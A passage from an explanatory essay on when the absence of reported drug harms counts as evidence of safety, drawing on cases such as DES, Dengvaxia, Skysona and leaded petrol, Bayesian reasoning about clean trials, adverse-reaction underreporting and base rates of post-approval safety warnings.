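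Real drugs might show more early cases than this for two reasons. Users differ in age, dose and health more than workers in one factory do, which widens the spread of latencies. Drugs can also speed up tumours that already exist. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, a 2026 paper mainly about phones, argues that many cancer risk factors may act on people who already have an undetected tumour, and that few act before one has begun to develop. If the pill speeds up an existing tumour in 1,000 of its 10,000 cases, with a median latency of two years and a dispersion factor of 1.65, about 83 of those 1,000 cases would appear in the first year. That would be enough to start an investigation if the cancer is rare.

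The measured factors are uncertain. Carter, Sposto and Preston (1992), in *Estimating the temporal distribution of exposure-related cancers*, point out that cancers that would have occurred anyway get mixed in with those the exposure caused. Short studies also miss late cases, so they understate the variation. But they also understate the median, and a longer median means fewer cases in the first year.

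### Four harms and when they appeared

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, fits Cremieux's claim about large numbers. After the second dose of the Pfizer mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, US doctors reported about 106 cases per million doses among boys aged 16 and 17, the group at highest risk. Symptoms typically began within two or three days, so the main trial was long enough to catch them, but it was too small. It gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people, and even if all of them had been boys of that age, only two or three cases would have been expected. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, six months after authorisation, when Americans had received about 300 million doses of mRNA vaccines.

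Fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, shows the opposite pattern. It had looked safe in earlier studies that gave it for two to four weeks. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health began giving it to 15 patients for a planned six months. In the thirteenth week one patient's liver suddenly failed. The researchers stopped the drug at once, but seven patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. The drug harmed nearly half of those who took it for a few months, yet a much larger four-week study might well have found nothing. So many patients fell ill within weeks of one another probably because they all took the drug daily and the damage built up inside their cells.

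From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A trial in the early 1950s found that it did not work. In 1971 doctors in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that is very rare at that age. The mothers of seven of them had taken DES during the pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters develops the cancer, usually in her late teens or early twenties. By the mid-1950s there were probably hundreds of thousands of exposed daughters, but the oldest were barely teenagers, so a survey of all of them might have found no cases.

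DES is also relevant to Cremieux's statement that no drug has severely harmed most of its users many years later. By age 45, 33% of exposed daughters had been infertile, compared with 15% of unexposed women, and 53% had had a premature birth, compared with 18%. These results don't strictly contradict the statement, because the daughters were not the users. But a common and serious harm went unnoticed for decades, in people nobody was counting when their mothers took the drug.

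The harm from Dengvaxia, a vaccine against dengue, could appear only after a mosquito infected a vaccinated child. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and the vaccine appears to act like a first infection in a child who has never had dengue, so the child's first real infection is more dangerous. Vaccinated children did better overall than the controls in the first two years, but in the third year the youngest were more likely to be hospitalised with dengue. In 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, reanalysed the trials according to whether children had been infected before vaccination. Among those aged 2 to 16 who had not, 3.06% of the vaccinated were hospitalised with dengue within five years, against 1.87% of the controls. Among those who had, the vaccine cut the figure from 2.47% to 0.75%.

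By then the Philippines had vaccinated more than 800,000 schoolchildren. More person-time from the early years would have made the evidence more misleading, because the average child was better off with the vaccine in those years. Following more children for a single season, however many, would not have shown what happened in the third year. Researchers needed both longer follow-up and separate results for children who had never had dengue.

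### Do vaccine harms always appear within weeks?

During the COVID-19 campaign, doctors often reassured people that vaccine side effects appear within weeks. Past cases mostly support this. In 1976 about 45 million Americans received a swine flu vaccine. It caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly 1 in 100,000 of them, mostly within six weeks. RotaShield, an infant vaccine against a stomach virus, caused a dangerous folding of the bowel in about 1 in 10,000 recipients, mostly within two weeks of a dose, and its maker withdrew it in 1999. Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination appeared even sooner. These harms come from the body's immediate reaction to the vaccine, which dies down.

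Some side effects take months to appear or be recognized. Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine that many Europeans received in late 2009, caused narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly, in some recipients. In one group of Finnish children, symptoms began a median of about six weeks after vaccination, but in some they took as long as eight months. Doctors in Finland and Sweden did not raise the alarm until August 2010, partly because narcolepsy is slow to diagnose.

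In the clearest exceptions, like Dengvaxia, the harm appears only after a later infection. In a 1960s trial of a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, 16 of the 20 vaccinated infants who later caught the virus were hospitalized, compared with 1 of the 21 infected infants in the comparison group. Two vaccinated children died. An inactivated measles vaccine from the same decade left some American children vulnerable to an unusually severe form of measles when they were exposed to the virus years later.

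The list of known vaccine harms is also biased toward those that appear within days, because doctors can link these to a vaccine most easily. If a vaccine raised the rate of a common disease by 3% ten years later, and almost everyone of the same age had received it, researchers would struggle to notice. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that nearly all the direct reactions discovered so far began within weeks or a few months. If a vaccine could make an infection worse, follow-up has to last until many participants have been exposed to that infection.

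### Skysona: too few boys and too little time

Cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy is an inherited disease, usually affecting boys, that destroys the insulation of nerve fibres in the brain and often kills within a few years. Skysona is a gene therapy for it. Doctors collect the patient's blood-forming stem cells, use a disabled virus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and return the cells after chemotherapy has cleared space for them. The virus inserts the gene at many places in the DNA, and an insertion close to a cancer gene can switch that gene on.

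*Hematopoietic stem-cell gene therapy for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy* (2017) was an interim report on the first 17 boys. Their median follow-up was 29.4 months (range 21.6 to 42), according to a later review, *Evidence Synthesis of Gene Therapy and Gene Editing from Different Disorders*. Fifteen of the 17 were alive without major disability, and none had a cancer caused by an insertion. The interim report concluded that the therapy might be safe and effective but that long-term safety needed more follow-up. Morgan, Galla and colleagues wrote in *Retroviral gene therapy in Germany with a view on previous experience* (2021) that the newer type of virus seemed to have reduced the problem of insertions causing cancer.

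When the FDA approved Skysona in 2022, 3 of the 67 boys in its trials had developed a blood cancer or its precursor, myelodysplastic syndrome. In *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy*, Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues (2024) reported seven cases, diagnosed 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months after treatment. By July 2025, according to an FDA notice published that August, 10 of the 67 boys (15%) had been diagnosed, between 14 months and 10 years after treatment. One boy had died from the treatment for his cancer.

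The interim report was misleading as much because it included few boys as because follow-up was short. With no cancers among 17 boys, the exact 95% upper limit on the risk is 16%, so the result was compatible with a risk as high as the one that emerged. Three of the seven cancers in the 2024 count appeared within 29 months, a rate of 4.5% among 67 boys. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cancers among 17 boys was 46%. Even if all ten cancers known by 2025 had appeared within 29 months, that chance would have been about 6%.

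The length of follow-up also mattered. The seven latencies have a geometric mean of 36 months and a dispersion factor of about 1.8, which is within the usual range for cancers, though the later diagnoses mean both figures are probably too low. With those figures, about 1 in 700 of the cancers would appear within six months. If doctors had treated 10,000 boys and followed them for six months, giving 5,000 person-years, they would have expected one or two cases, whereas they found seven by following 67 boys for several years.

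The 17 boys also belonged to the trial with fewer cancers. *Lentiviral Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* covers all 32 boys in that trial, with a median follow-up of six years. The only cancer reported in the trial by 2024 came at month 92. In the second trial, 6 of 35 boys had developed cancer by 2024. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it may be random, or the second trial may have treated its patients in a way that raised the risk.

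In 2025 the FDA restricted Skysona to boys who have no matched stem-cell donor. The revised label (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, 2025) calls for lifelong monitoring, with blood counts at least every three months for the first fifteen years. Another gene therapy, Zolgensma, which uses a different kind of virus, is now under similar scrutiny because its maker has received nine reports of tumours in treated patients (McKenzie, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, 2026). More cancers may still appear among boys treated with Skysona. The FDA had counted ten by July 2025, and the longest gap between treatment and diagnosis was ten years. Skysona's second trial began in 2019, so no boy in it was even seven years past treatment at the time of that count.

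## When is the absence of reported harm evidence of safety?

Statisticians often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, while some philosophers and writers on probability say that it is. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, and a doctor interpreting a trial with no liver failures needs both arguments.

### The statisticians' warning

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. One trial they cite treated bleeding veins in the gullet with either the drug octreotide or sclerotherapy, an injection that closes the veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for. They found no significant difference and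 concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

The same mistake can hide a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the value of streptokinase, the main drug in these trials, because most individual results looked like failures.

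Researchers still mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation of non-statistically significant results … was common* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) examined 50 trials from four leading medical journals, none with a significant result on its main outcome. In 28 of the abstracts, the researchers concluded that the treatments did not differ. In another 19, they stressed that the difference was not significant, which is true but tells readers little. In one, they acknowledged uncertainty. Only four of the 50 gave any justification for a finding of no difference.

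One of the trials that Hemming and colleagues discuss compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a sham procedure in 230 patients with chest pain. Patients who had the real procedure could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer, with a confidence interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42 seconds more. The 30-second gain that the investigators had designed the trial to detect was still quite possible, but they wrote that the procedure did no better than a placebo. Trials are usually even worse at measuring harms than benefits, so a statement that harms "did not differ" deserves even more suspicion.

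### Why a clean result always counts for something

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning, defends the opposite slogan in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The argument takes only a few lines of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the invented heart pill causes liver failure, and let E be the event that its trial records at least one case. Write P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. A case is more probable if the pill is harmful than if it is not:

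P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

The trial either records a case or doesn't, so under each hypothesis the two probabilities add up to 1:

P(no E | H) = 1 − P(E | H)

P(no E | not H) = 1 − P(E | not H)

A trial is more likely to find cases if the pill is harmful, so it is less likely to find none, and P(no E | H) < P(no E | not H). Finding none therefore has to lower the probability that the pill is harmful. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": an experiment that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it. He was replying to Elliott Sober, who concluded from the same argument that the statisticians' slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false. Sober suggested reading it as a claim that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence.

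Yudkowsky's example comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought they were waiting for the right moment. A secret network might well have waited, but a lack of sabotage was even more likely if there was no network, so each month without sabotage was evidence against one. People who take a lack of reported side effects as a sign of a cover-up make the same mistake. A cover-up could explain the lack of reports, but a safe drug would explain it at least as well.

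### How far a clean trial should change a doctor's mind

The argument so far shows only the direction of the change. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The prior is the probability a doctor gives to a harm before seeing the trial, and the posterior is the probability afterwards.

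Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the pill causes liver failure in 1 in 1,000 users within six months. If it does, the trial of 3,000 people had only a 5% chance of recording no cases. If it doesn't, a clean result was almost certain, because liver failure is so rare in people who aren't taking the pill. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20 to 1 in favour of no harm. The posterior is

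(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.0055

or about 0.6%. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Suspected harm | Prior | Chance of a clean trial if the harm is real | Likelihood ratio for no harm | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure in 1 in 1,000, doctors recognise every case | 10% | 5% | 20 | 0.6% |
| Liver failure in 1 in 1,000, doctors recognise half the cases | 10% | 22% | 4.5 | 2.4% |
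| Liver failure in 1 in 10,000, doctors recognise every case | 10% | 74% | 1.35 | 7.6% |
| A cancer that begins to appear in the third year | 2% | 100% | 1 | 2% |

The trial tells the doctor nothing about the cancer, since nobody could have had it within six months whether or not the pill causes it. Before the trial, the liver was the bigger worry. Afterwards the cancer is more than three times as probable as liver failure at 1 in 1,000, although no new evidence points to it. (The priors are invented; real ones would come from similar drugs and from what the pill does in the body.)

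The absence of reported harm is never evidence against safety, but it may be little or no evidence for it. It is informative only to the extent that the harm, if real, would have shown up by now.

### Can people agree on how likely silence was?

Strevens defends a reading of the statisticians' slogan that is consistent with the proof. He imagines an expedition looking for fossils of a creature intermediate between two species. If the expedition finds one, everybody has to agree that the creature existed. If it finds none, everybody can agree that this counts slightly against the creature's existence, but not on how much. The strength of this evidence depends on where the animals lived, how often their remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right places, and experts disagree about all of these. Strevens therefore takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is typically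 not *objective* evidence of absence, where evidence is objective to the extent that people can agree on its strength.

He says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. He also accepts that, on this interpretation, fruitless searching would never count as scientific evidence that something does not exist unless the searchers had looked everywhere. He calls that "a rather extreme doctrine", and it would mean that decades of good research on a drug could never show that it was probably safe.

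But his point about disagreement applies directly to drugs. If a pill harms the liver, the probability of a clean trial depends on how often it does so. Suppose three doctors all start with a 10% prior that the pill is harmful, and all update correctly after a clean trial. The first thinks that a harmful pill would harm 1 user in 1,000, and ends at 0.6%. The second expects 1 in 10,000, and ends at 7.6%. The third thinks the two rates equally plausible, which makes the chance of a clean trial about 40% if the pill is harmful, and ends at 4.2%.

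In a trial, researchers can narrow the disagreement by stating how large a harm they want to rule out and testing every participant's liver. After a drug goes on sale, nobody knows how many cases doctors miss, so Strevens's objection is much stronger.

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* takes a more practical view, based on research into the earth's distant past. Scientists in that field seldom expect to find much evidence even for true hypotheses, yet they still argue from its absence. Brewer thinks this is justified because the argument gives them a framework for investigating its assumptions. In drug safety, a lack of reported liver damage would be a reason to find out whether doctors are testing the livers of people who take the drug.

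### A trial can be decisive about benefit and nearly silent about harm

People can also take the warning against misreading null results too far. In *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, Perneger and Gayet-Ageron collected 169 non-significant main results from trials published in six leading journals in 2021. For each, they compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that the treatment worked as well as the researchers had assumed when planning the trial. The likelihood ratio in favour of no effect exceeded 10 for 69% of the results and 100 for 52%. Fifteen results (9%) favoured the treatment. At a ratio of 100, someone who was 90% sure that a treatment worked should become about 92% sure that it doesn't.

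These ratios depend on how large a benefit the researchers assumed when planning the trial. In two trials with similar results, the ratio was close to 1 where the researchers had assumed a 21% reduction in risk, and 9.6 where they had assumed 30%. A larger assumed benefit is easier to reject, but a smaller benefit that patients would still value may remain possible.

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron looked only at benefits, but their method also works for harms. If a trial finds no difference between its groups, the likelihood ratio against a suspected effect is e^(A²/2), where A is the size of that effect in standard errors. For a benefit that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, A is 2.8 and the ratio is about 50. Suppose the same trial has 3,000 people per group, and the treatment is suspected of doubling the risk of some illness from 1 to 2 in 1,000. A is then only 1, so identical results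 in both groups give a ratio of about 1.65, which would lower a 10% prior for the harm to 6.3%. The formula is rough with so few cases, but a trial can clearly settle whether a drug works while providing little evidence about a rare harm.

### "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

Most patients never read a trial and assume that if a drug were dangerous, somebody would have told them. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls the situation in which this reasoning works "epistemic coverage". Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) list his conditions in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. There must be a source that would find out about the danger, and it must investigate and report reliably. It must have had enough time to do so and have reported nothing. Any report from the source must also be able to reach the person relying on it.

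These conditions hold only for some harms. If a popular drug often caused sudden liver failure within weeks, doctors would notice, newspapers would cover it and most users would hear about it. If the drug gave a few more middle-aged people heart attacks, no doctor would see anything unusual in those patients. If it caused cancer after ten years, there would be no cases to report in the second year.

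News of harm also has to pass from the doctor to the regulator or company, then to other doctors or the press, and then to patients. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, argues that coverage protects the broad outlines of beliefs that matter to public policy, but not fine details or obscure subjects. Few people would hear if scientists slightly revised their estimate of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Similarly, most users may never learn that a regulator has added a rare side effect to a leaflet.

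Levy, who uses the idea to defend trust in experts, admits that coverage depends on whether the experts and the news media are reliable, and that a person may have no way of telling. Someone who relies on a broken reporting system can feel as well informed as someone who relies on a good one.

### What doctors do not report

Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on voluntary reports of suspected harm from doctors and patients. *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Due, 2024) cites estimates that 90 to 95% of suspected reactions go unreported. The usual source for this range is a 2006 review. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* warns that the true extent of underreporting is unknown and may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions.

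Doctors often fail to report even life-threatening reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that counted 674 episodes in six years of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which sheets of skin come away from the body. The national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of them. Reporting rates were higher elsewhere, at 71.6% for 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre and 47.5% for 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction.

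That range makes an absence of reports hard to interpret. If a million people take the heart pill for a year and it causes liver failure in 1 in 100,000 of them, there will be ten cases. If doctors report 4% of cases, there is a 67% chance that the regulator receives no reports. If they report 47.5%, the chance is under 1%. The likelihood ratio in favour of no harm is therefore about 1.5 at the lower reporting rate and over 100 at the higher one, and the regulator seldom knows which rate applies.

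In the 1970s William Inman, a pioneer of drug monitoring, blamed missing reports of harm on doctors' "deadly sins". These included not knowing how to report, never getting round to it, fear of being sued, guilt about having harmed a patient, and wanting to save up cases for a publication. Later researchers added others, such as the belief that a single case makes no difference. Due summarises two reviews, from 2009 and 2023, that found ignorance and lethargy to be the main causes.

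The 2023 review found that complacency, the belief that regulators let only safe drugs onto the market, had become more common. Complacency is especially troublesome because it reinforces itself. Doctors who trust a drug don't suspect it when a patient falls ill, so they send no reports, and the lack of reports gives everyone another reason to trust the drug.

Due argues that evidence-based medicine has entrenched some of these attitudes by ranking controlled studies far above single cases. A doctor who has learned to distrust anecdotes may feel foolish reporting one, although regulators need them to decide what to investigate. Due doesn't blame evidence-based medicine alone, since Inman described the problem more than a decade before the movement took hold.

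Reports of harm have helped bring about the withdrawal of several drugs, including cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that destroyed some users' muscles. They are less effective at revealing harms that look like ordinary illness. The painkiller rofecoxib was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial linked it to about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as a placebo.

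### How leaded petrol stayed on sale

Mistaking a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety shaped public policy on leaded petrol for about forty years. In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers who handled the additive at a New Jersey plant died within days of one another. The US Bureau of Mines then published animal experiments, paid for by General Motors, and concluded from them that the public was safe. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, critics including the dean of Harvard Medical School replied that the researchers had used too few animals and exposed them too briefly.

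In May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, held a conference on the danger of leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. If he was right, years would pass without visible harm, so such years would not be evidence against him.

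Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, gave the industry's answer. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reprints his speech. Kehoe promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that "an actual hazard exists". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". The principle that a product stays in use until critics prove that it does harm became known as the Kehoe rule or paradigm.

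A committee of experts reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body led to chronic disease, and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for that research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. The lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory, paid nearly all of his salary and financed most of his work. Needleman and Gee write that almost nobody did independent research for several decades.

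The Cry Wolf Project quotes Kehoe telling a Senate hearing in 1966 that there was "no evidence" that leaded petrol had introduced a public health danger. Nriagu reports that by the early 1970s Americans were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in their cars. The Oxford Lead Symposium lists a similar claim from the later debate, that there was no evidence that airborne lead from petrol made any group of the general population ill, even in towns with heavy traffic.

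Kehoe counted only obvious illness as lead poisoning, and said that it had not occurred in young children with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Researchers have since found damage to children's brains at about 5 micrograms per decilitre and below, roughly a sixteenth of his level. No doctor can see that a particular child has lost a few IQ points, and comparison was difficult because nearly everyone had absorbed lead. Kehoe regarded the usual amount as natural, but in 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural level. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the damage from leaded petrol included lower intelligence in children, and heart disease, strokes and early deaths in adults.

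Kehoe's principle of waiting for proof of harm is sensible only if somebody is searching for harm in a way that would find it. With leaded petrol, the companies that promised to stop if anyone found harm also controlled nearly all the research. The principle is still partly reasonable, because nobody can be absolutely certain that any substance is safe, as a defender of leaded petrol pointed out in 1975. At the 1925 conference, a New York doctor had proposed withholding leaded petrol until somebody conclusively showed that it was not poisonous, a strict form of what people now call the precautionary principle. Few useful products could meet that standard.

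### "Not ruled out" is not the same as likely

The opposite error is to treat every harm that has not been ruled out as a serious possibility. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its web page on autism and vaccines. According to *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, the CDC now called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. A health department spokesman defended the wording in NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) and said that the department had launched a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism. Autism and disability organisations replied in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) that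 dozens of good studies covering millions of people had found no causal link.

No study can rule out every possible effect of a treatment on a disease, because a confidence interval always has some width. It is more useful to ask how large an effect the results still allow. A Danish study of about 657,000 children, published in 2019, found 7% fewer autism diagnoses among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with a confidence interval from 15% fewer to 2% more.

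The CDC's defenders could answer that children usually receive this vaccine after their first birthday, and that researchers have studied it more than the vaccines given earlier. That is a fair reason to look at the earlier ones. In 2025 another Danish team studied the aluminium salts that many of them contain, in 1.2 million children, and found no increase in autism among those who had received more. Autism usually becomes apparent in early childhood, and both teams followed children long enough to see it. If these vaccines caused a substantial share of autism, researchers would very probably have found the link by now.

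People who make this error about a new drug argue that because nobody can rule out cancer, the pill probably causes it. In the invented example, the probability of the late cancer was 2% both before and after the trial. Neither the clean result nor the short length of the trial is a reason to change that figure. A 2% chance of a serious harm may still put some people off the drug.

### What "no evidence of long-term harm" can mean

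In their 1995 note, Altman and Bland asked whether people could be comfortable with official statements that there was no evidence of some danger. Two of their examples turned out differently. One was the possible spread of mad cow disease to people. Seven months later, the British government announced that eating infected beef had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease. The other was a theory that antimony in cot mattresses caused some sudden infant deaths. An expert inquiry rejected that theory in 1998.

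Altman and Bland advise anyone told there is no evidence that A causes B to ask first whether there is any information at all. If there is, they advise asking how large an effect is consistent with the data, rather than accepting a statement that the result was not significant.

When regulators approve the heart pill, its maker could truthfully say that there is no evidence of long-term harm, but it could have said the same before testing the pill on anyone. Researchers have followed users of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed since the late 1950s, for decades. They found a shortage of vitamin B12 in some long-term users, which suggests that they could detect slow harms. The absence of other reported long-term harms is therefore much stronger evidence of safety for metformin than for the heart pill.

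A doctor prescribing the heart pill could say something more useful in about the same time: "Three thousand people took this for six months and none of them had liver failure. If it caused liver failure in many more than 1 in 1,000 people over that time, we would almost certainly have seen it. Nobody has taken it for longer than that, so we don't know whether it causes problems that take years to develop."

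## What should one expect before any long-term data exist?

After the heart pill's trial found no harms, the doctor lowered the estimated chance of liver failure but left the invented 2% chance of a late cancer unchanged. Estimates of harms that take years to appear still depend almost entirely on the prior.

A sensible estimate of a new treatment's risk starts from the base rate, or how often similar treatments have caused harm. The doctor then raises or lowers the estimate based on the new treatment's features, such as its dose, how long people will take it, and what it does in the body.

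### How often new drugs turn out to have a problem

*Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a post on a medical college's library website, gives the abstract of a 2017 study by Downing, Shah and colleagues. They followed the 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 left the market over safety, received a new boxed warning (the strongest kind on a US label), or were the subject of an FDA safety communication, which is a public alert about a risk. Only three of the 71 left the market.

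*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) gives older figures. The researchers searched 26 annual volumes of the Physicians' Desk Reference, a standard American drug handbook, for boxed warnings added after a drug's approval. Of 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 had gained a boxed warning or left the market. Many of the drugs had been approved only recently. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of either outcome within 25 years.

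For Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) counted only withdrawals. Three of the 22 withdrawals were not clearly for a safety problem. Another, of the diabetes drug troglitazone, involved a drug that had never gone on sale there because of a dispute over its price.

Two further studies counted a much wider range of safety actions, including new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label as well as more serious steps. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early based on a surrogate endpoint. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covers drugs for rare diseases.

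| Study | Drugs | What counted | Share affected | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222, US, 2001–2010 | Boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 32% | Median 4.2 years |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, US, 1975–1999 | Boxed warning or withdrawal | 10% so far, 20% estimated over 25 years | Half of changes within 7 years |
| Lexchin | 528, Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% | Median 3.5 years |
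| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, US, 2011–2020 | Any new warning or withdrawal | 69% | Median 2.2 years |
| Fan and colleagues | 214 rare-disease drugs, US, 1999–2018 | Any safety change to the label | 69% | Not given for all changes |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. Of the 52 cancer drugs, six gained a boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market. So at most 12 (23%) would have counted under Downing and colleagues' definition, compared with the 36 that Mooghali and colleagues report.

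None of these percentages is a user's chance of being harmed. Suppose a third of new drugs each harm 1 user in 1,000 in a way the trials missed, and the rest harm nobody. Someone who takes a randomly chosen new drug then has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being harmed.

The delays researchers find also depend on how long they track the drugs. The Hospitalist reports that when Lasser's group extended its count to 748 drugs approved up to 2009, half of the boxed warnings had come after 12 years on the market, and some withdrawals after as long as 30. The typical delay probably grew because the longer tracking period captured later warnings. Seven years on the market does not make a drug safe. In Lexchin's list, synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment, was on sale for 21 years before it was withdrawn over cancer. *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002) reports that the FDA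 said the 2002 study overstated the problem.

These counts allow a rough check on the invented 2% for a late cancer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that cancer was a reason for 61 of the 462 withdrawals, or 13%. If about 4% of new drugs are withdrawn, and 13% of those withdrawals involve cancer, then about 0.5% of new drugs are withdrawn at least partly because of cancer. As an estimate of how many new drugs cause cancer, 0.5% could be too high, because some of those withdrawals rested only on animal tests, or too low, because a drug that causes cancer may get only a warning or go unnoticed. For an ordinary daily pill, 2% looks cautious but not absurd.

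### Which drugs had more trouble

In Downing and colleagues' data, psychiatric drugs had safety events at 3.8 times the rate of other drugs, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.1. Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of drugs without it. Biologics (medicines made from living cells) and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline each had 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had about half the rate of the rest, perhaps because applications with the fewest problems were approved fastest.

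The psychiatric figure needs careful interpretation because one discovery could add an event to several drugs. During those years, the FDA put boxed warnings on whole groups of psychiatric drugs at once, including antidepressants (for suicidal thoughts in young people) and newer antipsychotics (for deaths among older people with dementia).

Among rare-disease drugs, Fan and colleagues found that those approved for long-term use had 2.7 times the hazard of a severe event, meaning a boxed warning, suspension or withdrawal. That fits the worry about harms that build up, although problems also have less time to appear in people on short courses. Drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval had eight times the hazard, partly because strengthening an existing boxed warning counted as a severe event. This was the only severe event for 23 of the 31 drugs affected.

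Warnings also tend to escalate. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports that monoclonal antibodies, a common kind of biologic, receive new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year. Only 0.9% a year came without an earlier, milder warning about the same problem. For a patient on one of these drugs, a new warning in the leaflet is a reason to think something worse is more likely.

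### What a regulator's action measures

Base rates built on regulators' actions are a poor measure of harm, though they are convenient because the actions are public and dated. The wider studies count a withdrawal after hundreds of deaths as one event, the same as a label change that adds a sentence about a rash. The base rates also don't include how many people were hurt.

The dates can mislead too. Lasser and colleagues' table lists six ACE inhibitors, the blood-pressure drugs mentioned earlier, that gained a boxed warning against use in pregnancy. The delay ranges from 1.5 years for benazepril to 11.7 years for captopril, but all six warnings first appeared in the 1993 edition of the handbook. They came from one discovery about one class of drugs, and the delays differ only because the drugs went on sale at different times. Warnings can also differ within a class. Three beta-blockers,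 which slow the heart, had a warning that stopping them suddenly could worsen heart disease, while three others had none.

Safety actions also depend on how hard people look for harm. Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. They think this suggests that active searching finds more harm. They may be right, but the FDA could also have required the analyses for drugs it already had concerns about.

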